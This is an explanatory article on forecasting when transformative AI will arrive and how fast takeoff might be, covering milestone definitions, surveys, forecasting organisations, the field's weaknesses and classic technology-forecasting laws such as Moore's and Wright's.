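# Forecasting when transformative AI will arrive and how fast: the research field and how it differs from technology forecasting

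## What AI forecasters are trying to predict

Forecasting transformative artificial intelligence means estimating when AI will change the world as much as the Industrial Revolution did, and how quickly its abilities and effects will grow around that time. Academic researchers, think tanks, online forecasting platforms and a few small non-profits do this work. They make two kinds of estimate. A *timeline* is a probability distribution over the date at which AI reaches a stated milestone. A *takeoff speed* is how fast AI capabilities, or their economic effects, grow between two stated milestones.

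Much of the apparent disagreement about dates arises because people have different milestones in mind, according to *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a review for the research organisation RAND. The review also finds that plenty of disagreement remains when everyone accepts the same definition and looks at the same data.

### What a forecast has to contain

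On 10 November 2026 the AI Futures Project, a small group that regularly publishes AI forecasts, moved its predicted dates earlier. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) wrote in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that a "Superhuman AI Researcher" would likely arrive in 2027, assuming no substantial deliberate slowdown. They also gave a 35 to 65 percent chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work would arrive before 2028. A forecast needs an event, a range of dates, a probability and the conditions under which it holds. Shortening this one to "superintelligence in 2027" drops nearly all of these.

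Lifland and colleagues define two milestones. A Superhuman AI Researcher is, roughly, AI so good that a company would rather have it and no human researchers than have the world's best human researchers and no AI. Top-Expert-Dominating AI, or TED-AI, is AI that beats top human experts at virtually all tasks. A system could meet the first definition and still be bad at legal work, so the two milestones could be reached in different years.

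The dates usually reach the public as a single "median year". For example, Eli Lifland's median for the Superhuman AI Researcher moved from about 2030 to 2027 (remark quoted on Zvi Mowshowitz's blog, thezvi, 2026). A median of 2027 means that Lifland thinks the event is about as likely to come by then as to come later or never. 2027 need not be the most likely year, and the median doesn't show how wide the distribution is. *Forecasting Transformative AI* (Gruetzemacher, Paradice and Lee 2019) reports a fuller distribution from a 2018 survey, which asked attendees of three AI conferences when AI systems would collectively be able to do 99 percent of the tasks that people are paid to do. The median answers were 25 years for a 10 percent chance, 50 years for a 50 percent chance and 99 years for a 90 percent chance, so the gap between the last two dates is about twice the gap between the first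 two. Fifteen of the 164 people who completed the survey gave answers that the researchers interpreted as "never", a possibility that a distribution over dates must also include.

The probability needs to be a number because "likely" can mean anything from a little over half to near certainty. Even a number is hard to check against one event. If a forecaster gives something a 50 percent chance and it doesn't happen, that doesn't show the forecast was wrong. Others can check the forecaster's *calibration*, which is how closely the stated probabilities match how often such events occur. When a well-calibrated forecaster gives events a 70 percent chance, about seven in ten of them happen. Checking this takes many forecasts with known outcomes, and nobody has those for the arrival of transformative AI.

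The condition is the easiest part to lose. "Assuming no substantial deliberate slowdown" makes this a *conditional forecast*, a statement about one branch of the future. If governments or companies halt development in early 2027, the forecast lapses without having been right or wrong. To get an unconditional probability, a forecaster has to weigh the branches:

P(event) = P(event, given no slowdown) × P(no slowdown) + P(event, given a slowdown) × P(slowdown)

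Suppose, for illustration, that the event has a 60 percent chance without a slowdown and a 10 percent chance with one, and that the chance of a slowdown is 30 percent. The overall chance is then 0.6 × 0.7 + 0.1 × 0.3, or 45 percent. A forecaster could therefore consistently say both "probably, if nobody slows down" and "probably not". Mowshowitz puts the chance of a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027 at somewhat under 50 percent, without stating a condition. He presents this as a disagreement with the AI Futures Project, and it probably is one, but some of the gap might come from the missing condition.

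*Resolution criteria* are the written rules for deciding whether a predicted event has happened. They are hard to write for milestones like these, because no company will replace its researchers with AI just to settle a forecast. Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* proposes a test for a prediction by Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models. The test lists several abilities, including automating the vast majority of white-collar jobs that people can do remotely. The prediction is clearly false if AI obviously lacks all of these abilities at the start of July 2027. Redwood Research also distinguishes being able to do the jobs from having enough computing power to do all of them at once, and guesses that the prediction implies capacity for perhaps a quarter or more of remote white-collar work in America. The test makes the prediction much easier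 to check, but someone would still have to judge what counts as "obviously" lacking an ability.

Because the milestones are so hard to observe, forecasters use proxies that are easier to measure. One is *training compute*, the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. Another is the score on a *benchmark*, a fixed set of test tasks with a rule for marking the answers. Sarma and colleagues accept training compute only as a rough supplementary threshold, because models trained with the same amount of compute can have quite different abilities and a developer can stay just under any official limit.

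The AI Futures Project had the same difficulty linking a performance measure to its milestone. It had been forecasting when an "Automated Coder" would arrive, meaning an AI so good at coding that the leading AI company would rather lose its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. The forecast relied on the *time horizon*, a measure by the evaluation organisation METR of how long a task (in skilled-human time) a model can complete at a stated success rate. In *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) say they do not know which time horizon would amount to an Automated Coder, or whether any finite one would. They have since added other measures, such as how much AI speeds up programmers at the leading companies. Even when a benchmark trend is well established, forecasters may still have to use judgement to link it to the milestone.

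### Transformative AI

The milestone that gives the field its name is defined by consequences. Karnofsky (2016), in *Some Background on Our Views Regarding Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, wrote for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, since renamed Coefficient Giving, and offered two definitions. In the rough one, transformative AI is AI that brings about a transition at least comparable to the agricultural or industrial revolution. Karnofsky thought this left too much to judgement and added a more detailed version, which AI can satisfy in any of three ways:

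- It can perform, without human help, all the functions of human scientists in developing some further technology, and that technology later gets the main credit for such a transition.
- It can perform, unaided and at roughly the cost of employing people, the tasks that in 2016 made up most full-time jobs worldwide or more than half of world wages.
- It is itself the main driver of such a transition, for example as surveillance technology or autonomous weapons.

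The second condition fixes its list in 2016, so the test doesn't change as AI advances. If the test were based on whatever people were doing at the time, it would keep getting harder to meet, because people move to other tasks when machines take over their old ones. Karnofsky admits that neither definition strictly implies the other and calls the detailed one "far from precise", but he expects that AI meeting the detailed definition would quite likely meet the rough one too.

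In 2016, Karnofsky gave at least a 10 percent chance of transformative AI by 2036. Open Philanthropy, the grant-maker, used the term for a change comparable to the arrival of farming. A short note it later published distinguishes this sense from ordinary talk of "transformative technologies" or a "4th industrial revolution". Consultancies and governments had been saying for years that AI was transforming banking or American life, but they meant much smaller changes.

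In *The Transformative Potential of Artificial Intelligence*, Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone (2019) sort the possible changes from AI into levels. They describe all the levels as involving *practically irreversible* change, meaning change that no motivated group could undo with the will, knowledge and resources it has. The levels differ in how many parts of life the change affects and how large it is.

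- *Narrowly transformative AI* could irreversibly change one domain, as nuclear weapons changed warfare.
- *Transformative AI* could change most important aspects of life and society, as electricity and the internal combustion engine did. A sign of it would be a rise in productivity across the economy.
- *Radically transformative AI* could do all that and also cause radical changes in the measures of human progress and well-being, on a par with the agricultural and industrial revolutions.

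Forecasts can be hard to compare because "transformative AI" has two meanings. Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone use the term for their middle level, which is a much smaller change than Karnofsky meant. Karnofsky's concept matches their top level, and forecasting work has mostly kept to his larger sense. Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone also point out that no single invention clearly caused a change of the largest kind on its own. Clusters of technologies, together with other features of society, seem to have caused these changes. AI might turn out to be such a cluster, in which case "the date of transformative AI" would refer to an accumulation of systems with no single launch date.

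### AGI, high-level machine intelligence and full automation of labor

Three other milestones compete with transformative AI, and all of them concern what machines can do, whatever happens to the world afterwards.

*Artificial general intelligence* (AGI) has no agreed definition. Karnofsky took it to mean a machine that could perform any intellectual task a human can, while OpenAI's charter refers to "most economically valuable work". A definition that requires all tasks is much more demanding than one that requires most, and whether physical work counts also makes a difference.

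AI Impacts, a group that has repeatedly surveyed AI researchers, defines *high-level machine intelligence* (HLMI) as the point at which unaided machines do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. An older survey used the term less strictly, for a machine that could carry out most human professions at least as well as a typical human, so the meaning of HLMI depends on the survey.

*Full automation of labor* is the AI Impacts milestone at which every occupation can be fully automated. Sarma and colleagues report that the median researcher in a 2023 survey put HLMI at 2047 and full automation at 2116. The gap is surprising because occupations consist of tasks, so the two milestones would seem to arrive together.

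Karnofsky meant transformative AI to be a mostly less restrictive idea than AGI or HLMI. An AI that could read the scientific literature, propose hypotheses and design experiments to test them might speed up technology as much as the Industrial Revolution did while being useless at most jobs. In principle, HLMI could also arrive without a great transition following it, if a machine could do every human task but law or public refusal kept it out of use.

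### Capability, deployment and transformation

A milestone can therefore have three dates, which Sarma and colleagues distinguish. The first is when a system with the capability exists, probably inside the company that built it and perhaps without outsiders being able to verify it. The second is operational deployment, when the capability is later part of widely used products or ways of working. The third is later still, when AI begins to have measurable effects on productivity, labour markets, national security or geopolitics at a significant scale.

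AI researchers tend to forecast when a capability will exist, while economists tend to forecast its effects. Sarma and colleagues give the example of a researcher who predicts AGI by 2030 and an economist who predicts no major labour impact until 2045. Both may be right, since effects can lag behind capabilities. The lag lasted decades when American factories adopted electricity, but it may be much shorter for software delivered over the internet.

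Which date matters depends on what the forecast is for. A ministry planning retraining schemes can watch the labour market, but an office worried about cyberattacks cannot wait for productivity statistics, because a dangerous system can do harm while it is still rare. In wargames held in 2024, participants recommended very different policies depending on how they defined AGI and how much warning they believed they had.

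Mowshowitz adds two events to the list: the moment when AI has taken over AI research and people are no longer really involved, and a "point of no return", after which human decisions can no longer change the outcome. Someone who fears a loss of control will care far more about the point of no return than about economic growth, and it could pass while growth figures still look ordinary.

### Two senses of speed

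In *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom measured takeoff by how long AI takes to go from human level to greatly exceeding human performance in virtually every domain. In AI Impacts' summary of the categories, a slow takeoff lasts decades or centuries, a moderate one months or years, and a fast one minutes to days. AI Impacts adds that the criteria for a takeoff having occurred are generally ambiguous. Without tests for "human-level" and "superintelligent" AI, nobody can tell when a takeoff starts or ends.

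Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, proposed in 2018 to define takeoff speed by economic growth instead. By his definition, a takeoff is slow if world output doubles over a complete four-year interval before the start of the first one-year interval in which it doubles. Doubling in four years requires growth of about 19 percent a year, so even a slow takeoff would involve faster growth than the world economy has ever had. Bostrom's slow takeoff could last longer than a human life, so two people who both predict a slow takeoff may expect very different things.

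The starting point also varies. In a 2023 report on takeoff speeds, available on Coefficient Giving's site, Tom Davidson mainly asks how long it takes to get from AI that is below human level but already hugely important to AI at human level. Davidson thinks the real disagreement is about this period, and Bostrom starts measuring only once it is over.

The economic measure can also diverge from technical progress. The essay *A “slow takeoff” might still look fast* imagines an economy divided into AI and everything else. The AI part might grow steadily for years while remaining too small to show in the total, then overtake the rest within a year or two. Economists would see a sudden jump even though engineers had seen the technology develop gradually.

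A reply under the essay tests this with arithmetic. Suppose AI is a perfect substitute for human workers, so that total output is human output plus AI output, and AI output triples every year. The first one-year doubling starts when AI output equals human output. If human output is 1, the total then goes from 1 + 1 = 2 to 1 + 3 = 4. Four years before that doubling starts, AI output was 1/81, so the total was barely above 1 and nearly doubled to 2 over those four years. Ordinary growth in human output supplies the rest of the four-year doubling, so the takeoff counts as slow.

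The result depends on the growth rate. If AI output rises tenfold a year, the first one-year doubling of world output starts when AI output is only an eighth of human output, since 1 + 10/8 is twice 1 + 1/8. Over the four years before that, AI has added only about 12 percent to world output, so the takeoff is fast. In this simple model, takeoff is fast when AI output grows more than roughly threefold a year. The essay's worry is therefore sound only above that rate, provided AI substitutes for people. If AI depends on human work that remains scarce, output will lag further behind.

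How statisticians add up output also matters. If AI made half the goods in a fixed basket, by value, ten times cheaper and left the other prices unchanged, the basket would cost 55 percent of its old price. If AI made those same goods ten thousand times cheaper, the basket would cost about 50 percent of its old price. A thousandfold difference in what AI can do would therefore make little difference to the price index.

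Timing and speed are separate questions under either definition. Suppose Ana expects human-level AI in 2030 and superintelligence in 2031. Ben also expects human-level AI in 2030 but doesn't expect superintelligence until 2050, so he and Ana disagree only about speed. Carla expects the same one-year gap as Ana but thirty years later, with human-level AI in 2060 and superintelligence in 2061. Davidson's report plots simulated futures with the year in which AI could readily automate all cognitive tasks on one axis and takeoff speed on the other.

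A forecaster's beliefs about when transformative AI will arrive and how fast takeoff will be may still be connected. If superintelligence arrives in a couple of years, weaker systems will have little time to spread through the economy, so someone who expects this is more or less committed to a fast takeoff in Christiano's sense.

### One history, several correct dates

A hypothetical timeline helps show how much depends on the definitions. In year 0, a laboratory has a system that outperforms the best human experts at all remote work, meaning anything a person could do from a computer. The laboratory keeps it largely to itself at first. By year 6, firms throughout the world economy have adopted it. In year 12, annual world economic growth triples from 3 to 9 percent. Robots have improved somewhat, but people still do most physical work.

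| What the forecaster means | When it happens in this history |
|---|---|
| TED-AI, as Lifland and colleagues use the term | Year 0 |
| AGI as "most economically valuable work" | Year 0 if only work at a computer counts, otherwise unclear |
| Wide deployment | Year 6 |
| A measurable change in world growth | Year 12 |
| Growth ten times faster than before | Not by year 12 |
| HLMI as every task, better and more cheaply | Not by year 12 |
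| Full automation of labor | Not by year 12 |

An engineer who predicted that high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) would arrive in year 0, a management consultant who predicted year 6 and an economist who predicted year 12 could all claim to have been right. A roboticist who predicted that HLMI was more than twelve years away could also claim to be right so far.

Transformative AI is harder to date. The system that set off the transition existed in year 0, but on Karnofsky's rough definition it counts as transformative only because of what followed. Even in year 12, a historian might want to see whether the new growth lasts before comparing it with the Industrial Revolution, so it might take until year 20 to conclude that transformative AI arrived in year 0. Some forecasting models avoid this wait by defining the transition with a numerical threshold. A common choice is the tenfold acceleration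 in the table, which this world has not yet reached.

The takeoff speed is also still unknown. At 9 percent a year, output grows by about 41 percent in four years, so neither of Christiano's doublings has occurred. Bostrom's measure of elapsed time can't be applied either, because the story leaves out when, or whether, the system became generally superintelligent.

### When capabilities are uneven

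The system in the invented laboratory could do *all* remote work, but real systems have been uneven, brilliant at some tasks and poor at others that look no harder. Researchers call this *jaggedness*. Sarma and colleagues describe a scale, proposed by Dan Hendrycks and others in 2025, that scores AI on ten cognitive abilities against a well-educated adult. GPT-5, released that August, scored 57 percent overall, with a severe deficit in long-term memory. Newer models have since overtaken GPT-5, but two systems could still have the same overall score and be good at quite different things.

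Suppose an AI does 95 of the 100 tasks in developing a drug better than any chemist but cannot do the other five. For example, it might not notice when faulty equipment has produced a misleading laboratory result. Under the AI Impacts definition, it is not HLMI until there are no tasks left that it cannot do. If its record across the rest of the economy is similar, it easily qualifies as AGI when that term means AI that can do most valuable work, and it probably meets Karnofsky's condition about wages.

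The effect on the world depends on which five tasks are missing, as well as how many tasks AI can do. If people still have to do those five, all the tasks must be done in sequence, and the five took 5 percent of the working time, the whole process can run at most 20 times faster, however fast AI does the rest. If they took 20 percent, it can run at most five times faster.

In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (2026), the technology writer Ramez Naam argues that benchmarks favour clear-cut tasks that a machine can mark. He cites data from inside OpenAI and Google showing that the tasks AI can handle in real, messy research work are much shorter than the published trends suggest. The evidence comes mostly from those two companies, with little from Anthropic. If Naam is right, a forecaster who uses a benchmark to predict when AI will reach a milestone will pick too early a date, because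 benchmarks miss the most important failures.

A sceptic could object to all such forecasts on the grounds that if AI abilities arrive unevenly, there may be no single threshold to cross, and a median year for "AGI" would be falsely precise. The objection is strong against AGI forecasts, because a forecaster can slide from "most tasks" to "all tasks" without noticing. It is weaker against milestones that depend on the combined effect of AI's abilities. For example, a company deciding whether it would rather give up its researchers or its AI has to weigh the AI's strengths against its gaps. World output also reflects that combined effect across the economy, but only after a delay.

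A forecast can also cover several thresholds instead of one, which shows where its author expects the hard part to be. In the 2018 survey, Gruetzemacher and colleagues asked separately about 50, 90 and 99 percent of paid human tasks. The median respondent gave an even chance of reaching those levels in 10, 25 and 50 years, so the step from 90 to 99 percent accounted for half of the wait. Someone still has to decide whether to count tasks by number, hours or wages.

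## How AI forecasting became a research field

People have tried to predict human-level AI for as long as AI research has existed. *Forecasting AI Progress* (Gruetzemacher, Dorner and colleagues, 2020) reports that attendees at the 1956 Dartmouth conference, which founded the field, answered a poll about future progress. Organised research on these predictions began much later. For decades the best-known forecasts came from individuals such as Hans Moravec and Ray Kurzweil, who argued that human-level AI would follow once ordinary computers matched the brain's computing capacity.

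### From Michie's poll to permanent organisations

In *Machines and the Theory of Intelligence*, the Edinburgh AI researcher Michie (1973) reported a poll of 67 British and American computer scientists working in or close to machine intelligence. According to AI Impacts' *Michie Survey*, the respondents fell into three main groups, expecting human-level intelligence in 20 years, in 50 years, or in more than 50 years. Some thought the danger of an AI "takeover" was negligible, and others thought it was substantial. Michie wrote little about the method, and it is unclear who ran the poll.

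Grace (2015) points out in *Michie and overoptimism* that the poll came three decades before any other known survey about human-level AI, and that the respondents don't seem especially optimistic. In 2015, almost three quarters of them could still have been right. The 50-year predictions expired in 2022, so now only the people who said "more than 50 years" can be. With no follow-up for 30 years, nobody could tell whether expert opinion was changing or why. Surveys became common only later. Gruetzemacher and colleagues count twelve major ones between 2006 and 2020, of which five were academic studies of experts.

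AI Impacts, which conducted the HLMI surveys of researchers, was among the first groups to work on the subject continuously. It has also collected historical cases in which a technology suddenly jumped ahead of its previous trend.

Open Philanthropy took up forecasting to decide how to direct its grants. According to *AI Timelines* (2021) by Karnofsky, its co-chief executive at the time, he and some colleagues suspected that AI might make this the most important century in history, and they took the arguments to AI researchers and economists to look for fatal flaws. They couldn't state the case precisely enough for anyone to refute it, so they put their effort into technical reports and commissioned outside experts to review them.

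The reports covered the computing capacity of the brain, the cost of training a model of that size, the chance of explosive economic growth and the history of AI hype. Another estimated the probability of transformative AI using only how long and how hard people had been trying to build it. Machine learning researchers, neuroscientists, economists and specialists in probability reviewed or advised on most of this work, but the reports on past AI forecasts and the long-run path of economic growth had no outside review. Karnofsky used all the reports and a survey of AI researchers to put the chance of transformative AI at more than 10 percent by 2036, about 50 percent by 2060 and about two thirds by 2100. *Red-teaming Holden Karnofsky's AI timelines*, by a volunteer team, later checked these figures against the reports and found them reasonable.

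Allan Dafoe's *AI Governance*, a research agenda written at Oxford in 2018, treated forecasting as groundwork for the study of AI politics and policy. Researchers would need to work out what transformative AI systems could do, when they were likely to appear, and whether their capabilities would arrive in sequence or many at once. The agenda considered sudden, broad progress first, because if most transformative capabilities arrived together, there would be little point in studying their order. The work would need people who knew about AI, economic modelling, the history of technology, expert elicitation, neuroscience and evolution, among other things. But GovAI, Dafoe's research group, counted only five full-time researchers in its 2018 annual report.

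Dafoe also proposed criteria for a good forecasting *target*, the event being forecast. As Gruetzemacher and colleagues summarise them, a target should be well defined, likely to happen in the near term, and useful to decision makers as a sign of progress. People should also be able to settle objectively and unambiguously whether it has happened. These requirements can conflict. It is easy to check whether an AI has scored 90 percent on a particular test by next December, but a minister may learn very little from the result. The arrival of AGI would be far more informative, but people would argue over whether it had happened, and by then it might be too late to prepare.

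Several organisations now produce forecasts, or the data for them, as a regular activity:

- Epoch AI publishes data on training compute, hardware, power consumption and training costs. It also builds forecasting models, including one that links AI capabilities to economic growth.
- METR produces the time-horizon measurements and runs experiments on how AI affects real work. In a randomised trial with early-2025 tools, experienced programmers were 19 percent slower with AI but believed that it had made them 20 percent faster.
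- The Forecasting Research Institute questions the same panel of experts repeatedly, which lets it follow how individuals change their minds. It also tests language models against superforecasters, people with top records in forecasting tournaments.
- The AI Futures Project writes detailed scenarios, of which *AI 2027* is the best known, and publishes the timeline updates by Lifland and colleagues.

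It is harder to say who funds this work. Open Philanthropy produced its own reports, so the funder also chose the questions and used the answers. Sarma and colleagues describe what the newer groups produce but say little about who funds those groups, though they call for clearer disclosure of funding and institutional ties. RAND funded their review from its operating income and philanthropic gifts and grants.

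### The 2020 research agenda

By 2020 the field was active enough for Gruetzemacher and colleagues to ask experts what it should work on, but they could find only 32 suitable people to invite. They ran a Delphi study, in which experts answer separately over several rounds and see a summary of the group's answers between rounds. Fifteen took part: five from academia, four from industry, four from non-profits and two from government. Twelve completed the final scoring.

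The experts first answered four open-ended questions about whether the topic was well defined, which questions and methods deserved priority, and what people were neglecting. The organisers merged the answers into two lists, one of research questions and one of methods, and invited the experts to discuss them anonymously. The discussion drew only two minor comments, so the experts hardly debated each other. They then scored items on both lists from 1 to 5 for importance and for feasibility, and could skip any item.

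The organisers report a general consensus that forecasting AI progress is "a well defined research topic" or, with appropriate effort, could be. Experts could agree with this whether they thought the field already existed or had yet to be built, so the consensus shows that they thought the project was possible but doesn't show much about how far it had got.

The table gives a selection of the average scores.

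| Item | Importance | Feasibility | People scoring importance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Question: how to validate forecasts of AI progress | 4.62 | 3.84 | 8 |
| Question: how to use forecasts to inform decision makers | 4.54 | 3.34 | 8 |
| Question: how effective long-term forecasting can be | 4.10 | 2.13 | 9 |
| Method: hybrids of statistics and judgement | 4.52 | 3.78 | 6 |
| Method: extrapolation | 4.07 | 4.40 | 6 |
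| Method: Delphi studies | 3.69 | 4.29 | 7 |
| Method: prediction markets | 3.18 | 3.71 | 8 |
| Method: forecasting tournaments | 2.99 | 3.93 | 8 |

The experts rated validation the most important question and thought it fairly feasible, using historical data and near-term progress. They rated the question of how well long-term forecasting works the least feasible to answer. They probably favored extrapolation partly because of a famous success in chess. In their 1995 textbook, Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig plotted the ratings of the best chess programs since 1965 and, by extending the line, correctly predicted that a machine would overtake the world champion in 1997.

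The low score for tournaments is odd, given how important the experts considered validation. Tournaments collect forecasts on dated questions and score them once the answers are known, which provides the kind of evidence validation needs. Unfamiliarity probably doesn't explain the low score, because five of the 15 participants had worked on forecasting platforms such as prediction markets. They may have thought that a good score on next year's questions is weak evidence that someone can forecast the next 30 years.

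These averages are weak evidence because so few people scored each item. The results table lists six people for the importance of hybrid methods, but elsewhere the organisers give the number of responses as five and as two. If there were six and one of them had given hybrid methods a 2 instead of a 5, the average would have dropped by half a point, putting extrapolation ahead. One person's score is less likely to explain the gap of about 1.5 points between hybrid methods and tournaments.

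The wording also seems to have affected the scores. Among the questions, a broader discipline for measuring AI progress, comparable to psychometrics for people, tied for the lowest importance score, at 3.00. Among the methods, the closely related idea of combining results into metrics for comparing AI with humans scored 4.20. The organisers also mistakenly left a question about the most important forecasting targets off the scoring sheet.

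The sample also leaned towards practitioners. All 17 experts who declined or ignored the invitation had published on the topic, while five of the 15 who accepted had not. The results are best read as a list of what some informed people thought worth doing in 2020. Gruetzemacher and colleagues published the agenda the following year in *Technological Forecasting and Social Change*, the leading journal of technology forecasting. They had found few broad studies of AI in that journal.

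### How far it has become a discipline

In 2021, Karnofsky still thought that no "field" of experts was devoted to forecasting when transformative AI would arrive. No job or credential made someone an authority on the question, since it draws on AI, neuroscience, economics, history and probability. Karnofsky particularly objected to relying on AI researchers alone, comparing this to asking solar or oil companies to forecast climate change. AI researchers have some of the relevant knowledge, but building a technology is a different activity from forecasting it.

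Karnofsky also doubted that the subject was suited to being an academic field. Predicting transformative AI seems closer to predicting who will win an election than to political science, which studies how governments and voters interact. Universities can still house such work, and Karnofsky conceded that climate science is an example.

To form a discipline, AI forecasters would need at least agreed targets, shared data, competing models, replication of one another's results, scored forecasts and independence from the companies they study.

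The fullest recent assessment of most of these is the 2026 RAND review, in which Sarma and colleagues call the forecasting infrastructure "immature". Language models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic drafted most of its text, and the researchers directed, checked and revised it. They removed errors, including references to nonexistent papers, and say they saw no sign that the errors pushed the analysis in one direction. They say it isn't a systematic review because most of the literature appears on blogs, forums and forecasting platforms rather than in indexed journals. Much of the field's most influential work has therefore never been peer reviewed by a journal.

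Researchers still disagree about *targets* for the events that matter most. They use competing definitions of AGI, and rewording a survey question can move the median answer by decades. Sarma and colleagues suggest that the disagreement may not be only about definitions. They compare the field to what the philosopher of science Thomas Kuhn called a pre-paradigmatic state, in which researchers don't share standards for what counts as evidence or even for which questions to ask. If that is right, collecting more data won't settle all of the disputes.

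The field's strongest point is its shared data. Anyone can look up Epoch AI's figures on training compute and costs, so forecasters who disagree about 2035 can at least start from the same numbers. Sarma and colleagues rate trends in compute and investment as highly robust signals and specific timeline predictions as weak ones. The biggest gap in the data is about how much AI is speeding up AI research. AI companies hold the best evidence on this, such as internal productivity figures and records of who or what wrote the code.

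The field has only a few competing models, and they come from a small circle of people. FutureSearch, a forecasting company that contributed to *AI 2027*, offers a rival view, expecting a takeoff driven by AI research to take much longer than in that scenario. In weather forecasting and macroeconomics, national agencies and rival research groups have spent decades refining their models against one another. With so few models of AI progress, similar answers might come from shared blind spots. Sarma and colleagues thank Ajeya Cotra and Daniel Kokotajlo, whose forecasts they assess, for feedback on their review, and also thank Arvind Narayanan, a prominent sceptic about rapid change.

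Replication has barely begun. Critics have written thoughtful objections to the assumptions behind Cotra's model for Open Philanthropy, which estimates the training compute that transformative AI would need. But according to Sarma and colleagues, independent researchers have not systematically tried to reproduce such models' results, look for coding errors or test other assumptions. The volunteers who checked Karnofsky's figures were testing whether he had summarised the reports fairly, which is useful but much easier than rebuilding the models. Sarma and colleagues propose paying teams to do this replication work and to list side by side what each leading model assumes.

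Scored forecasts exist for short-range questions, such as how well AI will do on a benchmark next year, but nobody can score a forecast of AGI until AGI arrives. Sarma and colleagues recommend tournaments on AI milestones six to 24 months away, a method that the experts of 2020 had ranked near the bottom of their list. Such tournaments would show who forecasts AI well over that range, though those forecasters might not do as well on longer-range, vaguer questions.

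The field's most public embarrassment was over its independence from AI companies. OpenAI paid for the development of FrontierMath, Epoch AI's benchmark of very difficult mathematics problems, and had access to most of the problems and solutions. The mathematicians who contributed problems did not know this, and the arrangement became public only on the day OpenAI announced its o3 model's score. Having access doesn't prove that OpenAI used the solutions to raise the score. But forecasters treat benchmark scores as evidence of how fast AI is improving, and OpenAI had the most to gain from a high one.

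Companies can also distort the evidence without paying for a test. Meta, for example, entered a public ranking with a specially tuned version of its Llama 4 Maverick model that differed substantially from the one it released. Forecasters and AI companies also share social networks and incentives, so they may make the same mistakes even without financial ties. A forecaster who avoided all contact with the companies would know less about what their newest systems can do, so disclosure and outside checks are more realistic remedies than complete separation.

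### The comparison with climate and epidemic models

Karnofsky imagines a sceptic who finds the discussion too small, homogeneous and insular, and who wants to wait until hundreds or thousands of experts have criticised one another's work and reached a consensus. He agrees that the discussion is insular but argues against waiting. If greenhouse gas emissions had started to rise only recently and climate science did not yet exist, he argues, it would be a very bad idea to wait decades for the field to form before trying to cut emissions. He also compares the situation to the COVID-19 pandemic, because the best available analysis points to something big and institutions have no routine for dealing with it.

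Sarma and colleagues similarly liken AI forecasting to the early stages of climate projection and pandemic preparedness modelling, when the stakes were high, researchers understood the dynamics poorly, and events were too rare to give regular feedback. Those fields had many of the same faults then, but their models could still help people prepare. For example, an epidemic model can get the number of cases wrong and still show that a hospital will run out of beds unless it acts early.

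The comparison with climate and epidemic modelling is a good reason not to ignore AI forecasts until the field matures, but it gives much less reason to trust any particular date. Early climate modellers could build on well-tested physics, and epidemic modellers had records of earlier outbreaks. AI forecasters have good measurements of compute, but no comparably tested theory of how much compute would produce transformative AI or what benchmark score would indicate it.

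Sarma and colleagues therefore suggest using the forecasts as military planners use scenarios, to prepare for plausible, serious events without first agreeing on how likely they are. Karnofsky adds that taking the forecasts seriously also helps improve them, since few capable critics examine a claim that few people have heard of.

A mature field takes time to build, and there may not be much time. Sarma and colleagues admit that if the shortest timelines are right, most of their proposed remedies would come too late to matter. They still recommend them because building forecasting infrastructure that turns out to be unnecessary would be a far smaller mistake than neglecting it.

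## How technology forecasting works and how accurate it has been

The experts in the 2020 Delphi study rated extrapolation and Delphi studies as highly feasible ways to forecast AI progress. Both methods come from technology forecasting, an older field whose practitioners estimate when a technology will exist, how well it will perform, what it will cost and how many people will use it. The National Academies' *Persistent Forecasting of Disruptive Technologies* (2010) traces the modern field to *Toward New Horizons*, a report in which a committee under Theodore von Karman examined the technology of the Second World War and its implications. In the late 1940s the RAND Corporation took up technology forecasting for the US Air Force. Since then, some forecasters have extended measured trends, while others have looked for better ways to collect expert opinion.

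### Moore's law

In 1965 Gordon Moore, who later ran the chip maker Intel, observed that the number of transistors on a chip was growing exponentially. He first expected it to double every year, and in 1975 he revised this to every two years, or about 41 percent growth a year. The Caltech professor Carver Mead named the pattern Moore's law, according to *Food Productivity Trends from Hybrid Corn* (2017). That paper is one of many later studies that looked for similar trends in other industries.

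Forecasters now use "Moore's law" for any technology whose cost changes by a steady percentage each year:

p(t) = p(0) × e^(μt)

Here p(0) is the cost today, t is the number of years ahead, and μ is the yearly rate of change, which is negative if the technology is getting cheaper. On a logarithmic scale, the cost follows a straight line with slope μ, so a forecaster estimates the slope from past data and extends the line.

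Solar capacity, for example, cost $256 a watt in 1956 (about $1,910 in 2013 money) and $0.82 a watt in 2013, according to *How predictable is technological progress?* (Farmer and Lafond, 2015). From 1980 to 2013 the price fell by about 10 percent a year, so μ is about −0.10 and the price halves roughly every seven years. For 2030, 17 years after the last price, the formula gives 0.82 × e^(−1.7), or about 15 cents a watt.

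The rate varies widely between technologies. In the same dataset, the cost of a transistor fell by almost 40 percent a year and the cost of milk by about 2 percent. The price of coal went up and down for 150 years with no long-term trend, and nuclear electricity became two or three times more expensive.

The formula predicts progress from the date alone, but the history of chips suggests that progress also depends on what people do. From the 1990s the semiconductor industry published roadmaps that set out what chips should be able to do in each coming year and which technical problems stood in the way. Chip makers and their suppliers planned their research and factories around these dates. Moore's law had started as an observation, but by then it was also a target, and companies spent heavily to meet it. Its long success is therefore weaker evidence that other trends will continue when nobody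 is organising an industry to keep them going.

### Wright's law

The aeronautical engineer Theodore Wright had proposed a different pattern in 1936, based on the cost of building aeroplanes. According to *Modeling of technological performance trends using design theory* (2016), he thought labour costs fell because workers gained experience with the manufacturing process and had better tools. He considered only improvements in how a fixed design was manufactured, and later researchers extended the idea to new designs.

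In Wright's law, cost depends on *cumulative production*, the total number of units ever made:

c(x) = c(1) × x^(−b)

Each doubling of cumulative production x multiplies the cost by 2^(−b). If b is 0.32, every doubling cuts the cost by about 20 percent. *From Sputnik to Starship*, a study of space launches, found that the cost per kilogram fell by 0.34 percent for each 1 percent increase in the total payload sent to space, or about 21 percent for each doubling.

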